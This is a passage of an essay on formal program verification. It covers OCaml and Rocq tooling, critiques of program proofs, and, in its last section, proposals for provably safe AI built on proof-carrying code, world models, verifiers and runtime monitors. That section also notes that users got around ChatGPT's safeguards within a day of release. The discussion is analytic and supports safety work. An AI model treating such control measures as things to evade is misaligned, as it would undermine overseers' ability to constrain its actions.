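OCaml also doesn't enforce the purity that the school's argument depends on. SPARK rules out a `Next_Ticket` function that changes a counter, but OCaml allows it, and its type looks like a pure function's. Seassau and colleagues point out that OCaml leaves the order of evaluation unspecified in many constructs and that compilers choose different orders, so the result of `next_ticket () - next_ticket ()` can depend on the compiler.

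### The integer gap

On a 64-bit machine, OCaml's integers have 63 bits, because one bit marks the value as an integer and not a pointer. The largest is 2^62 − 1, or 4,611,686,018,427,387,903. Here is the midpoint function again, with a contract in Gospel, a specification language for OCaml:

```ocaml
let midpoint l h = (l + h) / 2
(*@ m = midpoint l h
    requires 0 <= l <= h
    ensures  l <= m <= h *)
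```

The contract is true over unbounded integers but not over OCaml's int. If l = h = 2^61, the sum is 2^62, one more than the largest int, and OCaml wraps it to −2^62 without an error. The function then halves this and returns −2^61 (−2,305,843,009,213,693,952) instead of 2^61. GNATprove reports the same mistake in the SPARK version because Ada's rules require an overflow check, but a tool that treats int as a mathematical integer would miss it.

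For a binary search over an array, the OCaml verifier Cameleer generates twelve verification conditions. They cover the loop invariant, termination, division by zero, array bounds and the two possible outcomes, but not integer overflow. The omission is harmless here because an OCaml array must have fewer than 2^54 items, so the sum of two positions can't reach 2^62, where OCaml's integers overflow. A binary search over numbers, such as one for a price or a square root, has no such size limit, so the sum can overflow.

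The gap also appears in the standard example for coq-of-ocaml, a tool that translates OCaml into Rocq. Formal Land's *coq-of-ocaml* takes a function that sums the numbers in a tree, replaces OCaml's addition with addition of unbounded integers, and proves that the sum is positive if every number in the tree is positive. This result doesn't hold for the OCaml program, which returns −2^62 for a tree containing only 2^62 − 1 and 1.

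Sometimes people deliberately run code that differs from what they proved correct. *Industrial-Strength Formally Certified SAT Solving* (2009) describes a checker that was proved correct in Rocq and then translated into OCaml. Replacing Rocq's unbounded integers with OCaml's int during translation made the checker 7 to 10 times faster. The paper calls such replacements standard procedure. This one probably did no harm, since a checker is unlikely to need numbers near 2^62, but the proof didn't rule that out.

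The rewritten body or the stricter precondition from the SPARK version also fixes the problem here. A programmer can instead use a library of unbounded integers and accept slower code. Rocq also has a built-in type of 63-bit integers, which lets a proof account for wrap-around.

### Gospel: one specification, several tools

OCaml programmers who want a proof about existing code can write contracts in Gospel. Gospel annotations are comments, so the compiler ignores them. This search function, adapted from Pereira's tutorial, may end in two ways, and the contract covers both:

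```ocaml
let find_index (key : int) arr =
  let exception Found of int in
  try
    for k = 0 to Array.length arr - 1 do
      (*@ invariant forall j. 0 <= j < k -> arr.(j) <> key *)
      if arr.(k) = key then raise (Found k)
    done;
    raise Not_found
  with Found k -> k
(*@ pos = find_index key arr
    ensures arr.(pos) = key
    raises Not_found -> forall j.
      0 <= j < Array.length arr -> arr.(j) <> key *)
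```

The loop exits by raising Found as soon as it reaches the key. The invariant is that no earlier position holds the key. If the loop runs to its end, the invariant covers the whole array, so the key is absent, as the "raises" clause requires for Not_found. The type of find_index doesn't mention Not_found, but callers can see from the contract when to expect it.

Cameleer translates the annotated program into WhyML, the same intermediate language that GNATprove uses, and Why3 passes the verification conditions to SMT solvers. Pereira's version produced six conditions, and Alt-Ergo proved all of them immediately. His merge function was harder to verify. With a limit of one second, three solvers proved only that it terminates, so he had to add two lemmas about sorted lists, which also needed proofs by induction.

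His contract for merge requires the result to be sorted but doesn't require it to contain the items of the two input lists, so a function that always returns an empty list would satisfy it.

Cameleer handles only part of OCaml. It cannot deal with recursive data structures that change in place, such as a linked list whose cells the program overwrites, because Why3 must know in advance which names refer to the same memory. For these there is CFML, which translates the program into Rocq, where a person writes the proof in separation logic. This is an extension of Hoare's triples in which a formula describes one piece of memory, and a star between two formulas says that their pieces don't overlap. Soares, Chirica and Pereira (2024), in *Static and Dynamic Verification of OCaml Programs*, give the example of an operation that moves everything from queue q1 to the end of queue q2:

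{Queue(q1, L1) ∗ Queue(q2, L2)} transfer q1 q2 {Queue(q1, []) ∗ Queue(q2, L2 ++ L1)}

The queues contain the lists L1 and L2 before the call, and ++ joins two lists. The star means that q1 and q2 can't be the same queue, a case SPARK excludes by rejecting the call. Separation logic also has a "frame rule". If {P} C {Q} is true, then so is {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R} for any R, so whatever else is in memory stays as it was. Gospel users don't write the stars, because Gospel assumes that arguments which may change are separate.

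The third tool, Ortac, turns a Gospel contract into run-time checks rather than proving that the code meets it. One of its extensions generates random sequences of calls to look for mismatches between code and contract. Soares and colleagues recommend running Ortac first and beginning a proof only when it finds no more mismatches. That seems sensible, since a failed proof attempt takes much longer to diagnose than a failed test. However, a specification written for proof may need changes before it can be used for testing. To test their queue, they had to rewrite one postcondition in executable form. They also had to drop the transfer operation, because the extension accepts only functions with a single queue argument.

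Ortac is the most ready of these tools for daily work. In *Open Source Formal Verification*, Schmaltz describes static tools such as Cameleer as still in progress and suggests that companies start with Ortac and prove only critical components. She works for Tarides, which develops Ortac.

### Tezos: translating OCaml into Rocq

The largest attempt to verify existing OCaml code is on the protocol of Tezos, a cryptocurrency. The protocol is the core that decides which transactions are valid, and it has about 100,000 lines of OCaml. The company Formal Land used coq-of-ocaml to translate it into Rocq, then wrote proofs about the translation. The company reports that 80% of the files have at least one formally verified property.

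A file with fifty functions meets the "at least one" criterion if somebody has proved a single fact about one of them. The figure therefore measures how widely the proofs are spread through the code, but not how much of the protocol's behaviour they establish. The stated aim of Formal Land's *coq tezos of ocaml* is to exclude certain classes of bugs in all possible executions, which is much less than full functional correctness.

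The protocol calls functions from its environment, a selection from OCaml's standard library. Formal Land either defined these functions by hand in Rocq or assumed their properties as axioms. In a post about keeping the translation up to date, Formal Land explains that it worked from its own branch of the protocol, with changes to the OCaml code. At one stage, according to *HOWTO*, a guide to the translation, everything worked except the interpreter and translator, for which the team processed only the interface files, which list the types of functions but contain none of their code.

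Coq-of-ocaml suits this project because the protocol is largely functional. The tool ignores side effects unless the program expresses them through a monad, a pattern in which functions pass effects explicitly in their results. The translation of ordinary OCaml code that updates variables in place would describe a different program. The translator has not been proved correct either, so a theorem about the Rocq text applies to the OCaml program only if the translation is faithful. Still, keeping machine-checked proofs up to date with 100,000 lines of changing production code is an unusual achievement. One update added nearly 10,000 lines to the translated code.

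### Extraction: from Rocq to OCaml

A team starting a new program can write it in Rocq, prove it correct there, and extract OCaml code from it. Rocq can also extract Haskell and Scheme, according to Filliâtre and Letouzey's chapter *Program extraction* in the Rocq manual. Extraction removes the proofs, which don't affect what the program computes, and outputs the rest as an ordinary program.

Rocq's types can express things that OCaml's cannot, such as a function whose result type depends on its argument. *Verified Extraction and Type-Checking for Coq in Coq* (Arends, 2025) gives an example that returns the boolean "false" when its argument is 0 and otherwise returns the number one below its argument. OCaml's checker would reject this function, so the extractor inserts Obj.magic, an unsafe cast. If the original program was well-typed in Rocq, the cast is harmless, but OCaml's checker can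 no longer confirm that the cast is harmless.

That was a practical obstacle at Tezos. *Making Tezos smart contracts more reliable with Coq* (2021) considers extracting the interpreter for Michelson, the language of Tezos smart contracts. The Rocq version used such types, so its extracted code could contain Obj.magic. The paper suggests writing a second interpreter in Rocq with simpler types and proving it equivalent to the first. The second interpreter's extracted code would be safe and would compile in the protocol's restricted environment.

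Programmers usually link extracted code with handwritten OCaml for input, output and speed, and they declare the handwritten functions in Rocq as axioms. Monniaux and Boulmé show how this can go wrong. Suppose a programmer declares that a function f returns a number of at least 3, but the OCaml code returns 0. Rocq then accepts a proof that a certain value is true, while the running program computes false. Or suppose f returns the next value of a counter. The statement f = f is a theorem in Rocq for every function, but the two calls in OCaml return different numbers, so the comparison is false. If a programmer has left out a case because it is provably impossible, the extractor puts a failing assertion there, and the program may reach it and crash with an uncaught exception. Monniaux and Boulmé prefer this to output that contradicts a theorem.

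*Embedding Untrusted Imperative ML Oracles into Coq Verified Code* (Boulmé and Vandendorpe, 2019) reduces the risk by having the Rocq program treat an OCaml function as one that may give a different answer each time, so no proof can assume that two calls agree. The opposite problem arises when extracted code has to replace part of an existing OCaml library. In *Implementing OCaml APIs in Coq*, Cohen notes that plain extraction cannot reproduce interfaces that keep state and throw exceptions, and he adapts the extraction process to support both.

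### The extraction theorem of 2024

For decades, the extractor was an unproved program. Forster, Sozeau and Tabareau (2024), in *Verified Extraction from Coq to OCaml*, built a new one in Rocq and proved it correct there. Since OCaml has no formal specification, they couldn't state a theorem about OCaml source code. Their extractor instead produces code in Malfunction, which specifies the OCaml compiler's intermediate language, and the ordinary compiler then compiles that code.

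Their main theorem says roughly this:

*If a Rocq program t of a first-order type reduces to a final value v, then the compiled form of t evaluates to the compiled form of v.*

First-order types contain plain data, such as booleans or lists of natural numbers, but no functions. *Verified Extraction for Coq 8.19*, the developers' announcement of an early release, adds that t must be closed (it refers to nothing undefined) and free of axioms. The theorem therefore does not cover a program that uses handwritten OCaml through an axiom.

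Plain data makes the theorem possible because it can be compared piece by piece. A list of numbers, for example, is a finite tree, and the compiled program is correct if it builds the same tree. A compiled function, however, is a piece of code, and it is correct if it behaves correctly when called. Rocq code can only call it with arguments that are pure and terminate, but OCaml code can also pass arguments that have side effects or don't terminate.

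Arends gives an example that crashes. In simplified form, the extracted code looks like this:

```ocaml
let value b = if b then Obj.magic (fun x -> x) else Obj.magic 0
let use b v = if b then (Obj.magic v) true else false
let assumes_pure f = use (f ()) (value (f ()))
```

If b is true, value returns a function and use calls it. If b is false, value returns the number 0 and use ignores it. This is safe in Rocq, where both calls of f must give the same answer. But an OCaml function can return false on its first call and true on every later one. OCaml's compilers usually evaluate the last argument first, so if f is such a function, value receives false and returns 0. Then use receives true and calls 0 as a function. The processor jumps to a meaningless address and the program crashes with a segmentation fault, an error that type soundness is supposed to exclude. OCaml's type checker accepts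 the program because the function has exactly the type that assumes_pure requires.

With the opposite order of evaluation, this call would have returned false and nobody would have noticed anything, which makes such a fault hard to find by testing.

Forster and colleagues prove a second theorem, which rules this out for functions whose arguments and results are all first-order. Any OCaml code may call such a function with arguments of the right type. An older result by Pierre Letouzey still applies to higher-order functions. As Arends summarises it, these functions behave correctly if every function passed to them agrees with some Rocq function on all inputs. Somebody has to check that by reading the OCaml code. A cautious team would pass only plain data between proved and unproved code, though this goes against the habits of OCaml programmers, whose libraries constantly pass functions around.

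Version 1.0.0 of the new extractor, for Rocq 9.1, was published on 13 March 2026, and its package page lists no other packages that use it (Rocq, 2026). According to the project's own description, MetaRocq's *Verified Extraction from Rocq to OCaml* (2022), it supports all of Rocq's constructs, but some parts remain unproved. These include the translation of infinite data structures, the generator for OCaml interface files, and inlining, an optimisation that users have to switch on with an option named "unsafe". In most of the benchmarks that Arends reproduces, the new extractor's code is somewhat slower than the old extractor's best output, by about 8 percent on a hashing program and nearly 40 percent on a benchmark called vs_hard.

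Work has begun on sharing the result with other proof assistants. *Peregrine* (2026) accepts programs from Rocq, Agda and Lean and translates them into OCaml, C, Rust and several other languages through a common intermediate form. The Peregrine Project lists its OCaml output stage as verified, but an end-to-end proof for every route is a long-term goal.

### SPARK proofs depend on OCaml programs

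Rocq is written in OCaml, as are Why3 and Alt-Ergo, which GNATprove uses. Engineers therefore rely on OCaml whenever GNATprove proves a SPARK check, even if they have never heard of the language.

Type soundness helps here because it makes it hard for memory corruption in one part of a prover to turn a "no" into a "yes" in another. But a solver can be well-typed and still use "less than" where it should use "less than or equal". Alt-Ergo also does its unbounded arithmetic with Zarith, a library that calls C code, and Monniaux and Boulmé list calls to C among the features that the type system doesn't protect.

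## The case that a proof cannot vouch for a running system

The SPARK team and the functional-programming school disagree about which languages suit proof, but both assume that a finished proof is a good reason to trust a program. Critics have disputed this since the 1970s, partly in reaction to Hoare's wording. University at Buffalo's *Can Programs Be Verified?* (2012) collects some of his strongest claims, including that people can in principle deduce from a program's text alone everything it will do in any given environment.

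### Proofs that nobody reads

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argue that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through discussion and use, and that fully formal proofs play almost no part. A mathematician explains the idea to colleagues at a blackboard, circulates a draft and sends it to referees. Readers who believe the result restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other proofs, and each successful use adds to their confidence.

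Mathematicians still miss mistakes in proofs. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. In a later case, an American and a Japanese group announced contradictory results about the same topological object and exchanged proofs, but neither could find an error in the other's. A third group then produced a proof that supported the Americans.

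Nobody reads a program proof this way. De Millo and his co-authors print one verification condition for a fast Fourier transform, about twenty lines of nested subscripts, and remark that such proofs are long and involved but shallow. They argue that people can't absorb or reuse these proofs, and so must believe them blindly or not at all. They don't think automation would help. They imagine a programmer who feeds a 300-line program to a verifier and comes back to a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED", but still doesn't know within what limits the program will work. They add that he would never actually see this message, because any program of that complexity has faults.

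They also deny that success with small algorithms will carry over to production software. The French national railway's payroll, for example, needed more than 3,000 pay rates. By one estimate they cite, user interfaces and error messages make up over half the code in a real system. Specifications for such systems change constantly, and they see no reason to expect a proof to survive a change to even a single line.

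The best reply is that a machine can check proofs. Mathematicians need many readers because any one of them may miss a gap, as Kempe's readers did for eleven years. A proof assistant's kernel checks every step, however dull. In *Fetzer* (2019), a mailing-list post, Ladkin agrees that mathematicians' proofs differ from what program verification needs, but doesn't think this rules out verification. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, commenting later on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), also said the paper made excellent observations, but objected that it set sensible engineering against only the most naive advocates of proof.

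The prediction about "VERIFIED" was wrong, since the iFACTS proof covered over 120,000 verification conditions. Contracts also address much of the worry about changed lines, because the proofs of other subprograms rely only on the changed subprogram's contract. The critics were partly right, though, because solver-based proofs sometimes break after a small edit. People do reuse each other's formal proofs, as the pattern-matching example in Rocq did with someone else's theory of regular languages.

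Mechanical checking leaves two of their objections unanswered. A requirement starts as an informal wish, but a program is formal, so the step from one to the other is informal and no proof kernel can check it.

The other objection is what they call the Titanic effect. Once designers feel sure that a system cannot fail, they remove its safeguards, and when it does fail, it fails badly. The designers of Euclid, a language meant for verified programs, made no special provision for handling exceptions because they expected no run-time errors. A SPARK team can similarly prove the absence of run-time errors and then compile without run-time checks. If a C program later calls the proved code with values that break its precondition, no run-time check will catch them.

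People still argue about how well the paper has aged. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach*, reports that a colleague of Harry Lewis wanted Lewis to leave it out of a collection of classic papers. Computational Complexity's *I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper* (2021) says that the paper's points had held up, but the debaters were De Millo and Lipton, and the moderator, Lewis, agreed with them. The paper's point about the informal step has held up, though its claim that verification is "bound to fail" has not.

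### Fetzer: a running program is a physical thing

The philosopher James Fetzer largely set these arguments aside. Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, held that the whole idea confuses two kinds of thing. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Deductive proof gives certainty only about abstract objects, such as algorithms.
2. A program that runs is a physical thing. It sits in a machine's memory and causes the machine to act. Fetzer calls it a "causal model" of the algorithm.
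3. People can learn what a physical thing will do only from experience, which never gives certainty.
4. So no proof can guarantee how a running program will perform.

*When Formal Systems Kill* (Abramson and Pike, 2011) quotes Donald Knuth's joking warning about a piece of his code: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it."

In *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili and eight colleagues (1989) called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and blamed the journal, *Communications of the ACM*, for publishing it. They said that Fetzer had invented the position he attacked, since no published work in the field claimed to guarantee what hardware would do. They added that his argument would apply equally to any attempt to learn about a program by analysing its text. Fetzer compared them to religious zealots and answered that he was arguing against Hoare. The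 editor, Peter Denning, replied that four computer scientists had reviewed the article and that it had gone through four rounds of revision.

Fetzer's reply is more moderate than his article's reputation. He distinguishes absolute verification, which is conclusive but doesn't apply to physical systems, from relative verification, which applies to them but isn't conclusive. He denies having called verification useless and objects to pursuing it in the false belief that it can guarantee performance. But in a newsgroup thread that Decot (1990) started, another poster cited Fetzer's article to support his own doubt that anyone could write a program prover at all.

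Ladkin refutes the unqualified claim that verification is impossible with a simple example. If a specification is logically equivalent to "true", a one-step proof shows that any program meets it, including one running on real hardware. The argument is valid, but such a specification gives no information about the machine, so I doubt it would have troubled Fetzer much.

A better reply is that program proofs are conditional, like the theorems of applied mathematics. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, compares them with Newton's mechanics. Newton proved theorems about a model of the planets. The model is accurate enough to land people on the moon, but nothing guarantees that it will still hold tomorrow. Paulson concludes that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks proof lets us abandon testing altogether.

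The conditional form is useful even though it gives no certainty. Suppose that a proof depends on assumptions A₁ to Aₙ, such as "the compiler translated this program correctly" and "the processor carried out each instruction as documented". The result can then violate the specification only if at least one assumption fails, so:

P(violation) ≤ P(A₁ fails) + … + P(Aₙ fails)

Fetzer is right that none of the terms on the right is zero and that we can learn how large they are only from experience. But they concern components such as compilers and processors, which many programs share and which engineers can study separately. Someone who relies on tests alone has to estimate the left side directly, over all the inputs the program may receive.

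Testing continues after a proof. Gerwin Klein told Paulson that his colleagues still test seL4, a verified operating-system kernel. They test code that the proof takes on trust, configurations that it doesn't cover, and timing. They also test verified code to check that its interface is what they intended. Paulson adds that, on the evidence so far, people don't find bugs in the verified code itself. He isn't a neutral observer, since he created the proof assistant Isabelle and co-signed one of the letters against Fetzer in 1989, but others can check this claim.

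### Smith and the moon over Thule

The sum above helps only if people know all the assumptions. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland indicated a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat didn't believe it, because the system was new, tensions weren't especially high, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The rising moon was reflecting the radar signals, which the designers had not foreseen.

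Smith (1985) argues in *The Limits of Correctness* that a correctness proof would not have prevented the false alarm. Every program works with a model of the world that leaves most of the world out. Some traffic lights, for example, detect vehicles by their metal, so a cyclist may wait a long time for green. The specification uses the same model as the program, so a proof that the two agree does not show whether the model fits the world.

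Suppose the Thule specification had required an alarm whenever strong echoes came from beyond the horizon. On the night in question, such echoes arrived and the program raised the alarm, so it would have met that specification. Smith thinks it "somewhere between misleading and immoral" to call this correctness and proposes the term "relative consistency".

Writing a better specification is harder than it sounds. Smith imagines ordering a refrigerator under a contract that requires an inside temperature of 3 to 6 degrees. The contract probably won't rule out a refrigerator that flings projectiles when the door opens, and a customer could put a running toaster inside and complain that the temperature is wrong. People fill such gaps with common sense, which programs lacked when Smith was writing.

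Simulations don't solve the problem either, because they rely on the same kind of model. Smith therefore puts more trust in long use in the real setting. But experts expected the missile defence system then under discussion in the United States to need at least ten million lines of code, and nobody could try it out in its real setting without a nuclear war.

This objection applies to laboratory tests as much as to proofs, since testers who hadn't thought of the moon wouldn't have tested for it. It is very strong against a verified missile-warning system but weak against a verified sorting library, because the relevant "world" for a sorting routine is a list in memory, which contains no unforeseen objects like the moon. Smith counts warehouse inventories and the flight paths of approaching aircraft as fairly regular subjects, and contrasts them with anything that depends on human intentions.

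Writing a proof may also help people notice a bad model. Smith grants that attempting a proof forces designers to make their model explicit, and that this exposes many simple bugs. If someone at Thule had been required to write down "only missiles produce strong echoes", a colleague might have thought of the moon.

Some researchers have moved towards Smith's view. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who signed the letter against Fetzer, has since written in a column that formal verification can show only "the consistency of two formal models". The blogger egdaylight discusses her column alongside Smith's paper.

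### VIPER: what did "proved" mean?

In the 1980s, the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a laboratory of the British Ministry of Defence, designed the VIPER microprocessor for safety-critical uses. The ministry licensed it to Charter Technologies. Promoters presented VIPER as the first commercial microprocessor with a formal specification and a proof that the chip conformed to it.

The designers described the chip at several levels. The top level specified what each instruction should do to the registers and memory. The next level, the major-state model, divided each instruction into stages. The block model below it described the chip's main components and how they worked together, and the level below that described the individual logic gates. A complete proof would have connected each level to the next.

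Avra Cohn, at Cambridge, worked on the upper levels with the HOL proof assistant:

| Step | What people had done |
|---|---|
| Top-level specification to major-state model | Cohn completed a machine-checked proof |
| Top-level specification to block model | Cohn completed part of a machine-checked proof |
| Block model to logic gates | The designers relied on simulation |
| Logic gates to the physical chip | Outside the reach of any proof |

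In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989), Cohn warned that logic cannot be applied to a physical device or a designer's intention, so a proof can only relate one description to another. Fetzer and Smith had made similar points, although Cohn rejected Fetzer's analysis. The American company Computational Logic later reviewed VIPER for NASA and found that it had not been formally verified in full.

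Charter sued the ministry in 1991, alleging that it had misrepresented the chip. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie wrote about the case in *Computers, Formal Proofs, and the Law Courts* (1992). Part of the dispute was whether the kind of careful hand-written argument that mathematicians accept counts as a proof of a chip's design, or only a complete formal derivation does. Charter went into liquidation before the case came to trial, so no judge ruled on it.

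The sceptics are often right about how people use the word "proved". A customer who hears it may well assume that the proof covers everything from the specification down to the silicon. Cohn's reports stated precisely what she had proved, but the marketing did not.

### Reliable software without proofs

Hoare later changed his mind about how urgently programmers needed proofs. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996), he attributed software's reliability to ordinary engineering practice: design reviews, targeted tests, defensive programming, and the steady removal of errors from products already in wide use. Proof had played little direct part in large programs. He still credited the theory with giving programmers concepts that improved their work, such as assertions.

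McKenney, a working programmer who knows the formal tools, gives formal verification its own chapter in *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) and spends more than a dozen pages on checking one part of the Linux kernel. He nevertheless holds that testing still finds most of the bugs in large parallel systems.

A little arithmetic shows why exhaustive checking has trouble with parallel code. Two threads with 10 steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. With 20 steps each, the number is 137,846,528,820. Tools that search through a program's possible states can treat many of these as equivalent, but the growth soon outruns them. (A proof assistant or a contract-based tool doesn't enumerate the cases, though people then have to supply the reasoning.)

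Testing, by contrast, can miss rare faults. If a fault appears in one run in a million, testers need about three million runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. Ten million users each running the code a thousand times a day would meet it about ten thousand times a day. This fits Hoare's explanation, since customers test a widely used product far more than its makers could. But the customers suffer the failures, and relying on them to find faults doesn't work for a system that has to be right the first time it is needed.

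It's also hard to conclude much from the fact that testing finds most bugs, because nearly every team tests and very few attempt proofs. Testing found most of the bugs in SHOLIS too, but proof of the specification found more faults for the effort than testing did.

### What failures can settle

Some of these disagreements are conceptual. No one can deduce with certainty what a physical machine will do, however long verified chips run without fault. Whether "correct" should mean "as specified" or "as intended" is a choice of words, and so is whether an argument by hand counts as a proof. Charter and the ministry could have settled the question about proof in their contract.

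Other disagreements depend on how proved systems fail. If De Millo and his co-authors were right that unread proofs deserve no belief, proved code should have about as many faults as similar unproved code. If Smith was right, investigators should find most of the faults in the model of the surroundings. Researchers could also test the Titanic effect by comparing how badly systems fail when their designers kept or removed the run-time checks. All these tests require proved systems that many people have used for years, which rules out Tokeneer.

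## The case for proving AI systems safe, and its critics

Smith objected that a proof relates a program to a model of the world and cannot show whether that model is accurate. Some AI researchers accept this and want to make the model part of the proof, where people can inspect it. Machines that could do great harm, such as DNA synthesisers and military drones, would then carry out an action only after checking a proof that it is safe, so nobody would have to trust the AI that proposed it.

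### Proof as a condition for acting

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) apply this idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They don't think training such a system to follow human preferences is enough, because malicious people can obtain a model and alter or misuse it. But no system, however intelligent, can prove a false statement, and proofs are easy to check. One checker for the proof language Metamath is only 300 lines of Python.

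Their basic component is proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in his 1998 thesis. Such a program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro extend this to physical devices through "provable contracts", secure hardware that checks for compliance with a specification before it allows an action. The chips that run AI would likewise refuse any program without a valid proof. Producing such programs takes four steps:

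1. AI discovers the necessary knowledge and algorithms, usually through the training of a neural network.
2. People write the specification, with AI helping them to make it complete.
3. AI turns what the network has learned into ordinary code.
4. AI proves that the code meets the specification.

The third step means that the finished system would generally not be a neural network, a claim that Tegmark and Omohundro call controversial. They argue that networks are powerful because they learn well, and that ordinary code can run just as fast once somebody knows the algorithm. A language model might write this code directly, or researchers might extract it from the trained network through mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its answers. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an AI may need to reach AGI level before it can put all its own knowledge into code, which some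 researchers think would be too late.

Omohundro responds to the halting problem by arguing that engineers can design systems to be provably safe, so they don't need to verify general software. SPARK's designers took this approach when they removed pointers from the language, but nobody can do the same with the parts of a human body or an economy that make proofs difficult.

### Why "the only path"?

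In their paper's subtitle, Tegmark and Omohundro call provable safety "the only path to controllable AGI". Their argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful adversary may well find.

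If a machine has a complete mathematical description and is safe, its safety can in principle be proved, since a proof could check every state one by one. In practice, the proof may be too long for anyone to find or store, so a safe system may never be proved safe. A memory of only 300 bits has 2^300 possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The argument is weaker still for a system that includes a laboratory or a crowd, because the axioms describe those surroundings only in part. If no proof exists, the axioms permit a violation, but that violation may be impossible in the real world. A proof excludes only attacks that the axioms can describe. The theorem explains why people who expect a superhuman attacker find even a large number of passed tests unconvincing, but it doesn't show that provable safety is the only path.

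### Specification, world model and verifier

The following year Tegmark and Omohundro joined fifteen other researchers in a broader and more cautious proposal. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three parts:

- The safety specification states mathematically which effects of the AI system are acceptable.
- The world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what people don't know about them.
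- The verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

In their formal definition, a policy is a rule that chooses the AI's actions, possibly at random, based on everything it has observed and done so far. The specification gives each pair of a policy and a world model a value between 0 and 1, such as the probability of avoiding a disaster. The verifier calculates or estimates this value, and the system qualifies if the result is within a permitted range.

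An ordinary contract, like the one for the midpoint function, relates a program's inputs to its outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues want to relate outputs to outcomes, such as whether somebody gets hurt, so they need a world model. They also sketch a definition of harm. Roughly, an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default, and a different event would have led to a better one. They call this definition a starting point and admit that it would be challenging to implement in a complex world model.

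They grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Low levels | Middle levels | High levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | No model (0), or a trained simulator that nobody can inspect (1) | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited (3) | Models proved faithful to the laws of physics (4), or a specification that holds in all possible worlds (5) |
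| Specification (0–7) | None (0), or the intuitions of human judges (1) | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties (3) | A complete encoding of everything people might want (7) |
| Verifier (0–10) | None (0), or improvised tests (1) | Automated tests that adapt to the system's responses (4) | A sound bound on the probability of failure (9), with a proof short enough for people to read (10) |

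A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. A level 8 verifier searches through possible inputs and can calculate at any time how much it has not yet covered. Level 9 includes ordinary formal proof, which shows that the probability of failure is 0 relative to the world model. One system can mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a much looser model of the people around it.

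Dalrymple and colleagues use two examples to argue that testing is not enough. ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory has since brought the rate below 0.4 percent per decade. The bridge example supports the use of theory in general, but bridge engineers also had many collapses to learn from.

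### How a proof can bound a probability

Suppose a robot stops when either of two sensors detects a person, and each sensor misses a person at most once in 1,000 times. If the failures are independent, both miss the same person at most once in 1,000,000. That calculation is a proof from stated assumptions. If fog blinds both sensors at once, the failures aren't independent, and the robot may miss people a thousand times as often as the proven limit.

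The world model can also be wrong, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this. Suppose somebody has proved that a policy is safe for n steps relative to the model, and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then:

P(safe for n steps in the real world) ≥ (1 − ε)^n

If ε is one in a million, the probability that the system stays safe for 1,000 steps is at least 99.9 percent. For a million steps, this lower bound drops to about 37 percent. A system that acts once a second takes a million steps in less than twelve days.

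The formula doesn't provide ε. Engineers would have to estimate it by observation, and establishing a value of one in a million takes as many trials as finding a software fault that rare. They would also have to assume that future conditions will resemble the ones they observed, and Dalrymple and colleagues criticise testing for relying on the same assumption. They suggest two ways to reduce the risk. Operators can authorise a system for a short period and verify it again before the next, which keeps n small. They can also run a monitor that compares observations with the model and hands control to a simpler backup system when the two disagree.

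Sometimes nobody can estimate the probability of an event, such as what a particular person will do. The model can then include a set of possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier must show that the system is safe for every one of them. Choosing the set is difficult, because if it includes a pedestrian jumping in front of a car at any moment, no moving car can be proved safe.

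### A DNA synthesiser that asks for a proof

Both papers use DNA synthesis as an example. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine terrorists who have an AGI design a virus, hire a laboratory to make its DNA and release the virus from drones. Under their proposal, the design AI would output only designs with a proof that they are safe for humans, the synthesiser would make only DNA with such a proof, and the drones would need one before they could fly.

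Dalrymple and colleagues divide the screening of DNA orders into their three parts. The specification requires the system to reject sequences that could help produce pathogens or toxic chemicals, and to accept sequences with beneficial uses. The world model relates molecular structure to disease. For each order, an AI they call a "bioengineering agent" must verify that the risk of harmful use is below a conservative bound before the laboratory makes the sequence.

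They also mention a much easier version, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the specification is a fixed list of forbidden sequences, the proof concerns a program that compares strings of letters, which existing tools can handle. The proof needs no theory of disease, but it doesn't protect against dangerous sequences that aren't on the list, and an AGI designing a new virus would presumably choose one of those.

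### Missing rules and missing data

Andrew Dickson published the most direct criticism of these plans in 2024. Proving what a physical system will do requires complete rules for how it changes and good data about its starting state. Dickson argued that both are missing for the threats that matter most. Chemistry, biology and the social sciences have no complete symbolic rules from which a prover could derive consequences, and nobody can measure a human body or a society precisely enough to supply the starting data.

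Omohundro replied that physicists do have complete rules for everyday life. The Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together cover everything that people ordinarily experience, and experiments connect engineers' formal models of fluids, materials and circuits to the underlying physics. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an earlier doubt from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who feared that the next revision of physics might make a safety proof irrelevant, but physicists are unlikely to revise the laws that govern a DNA synthesiser.

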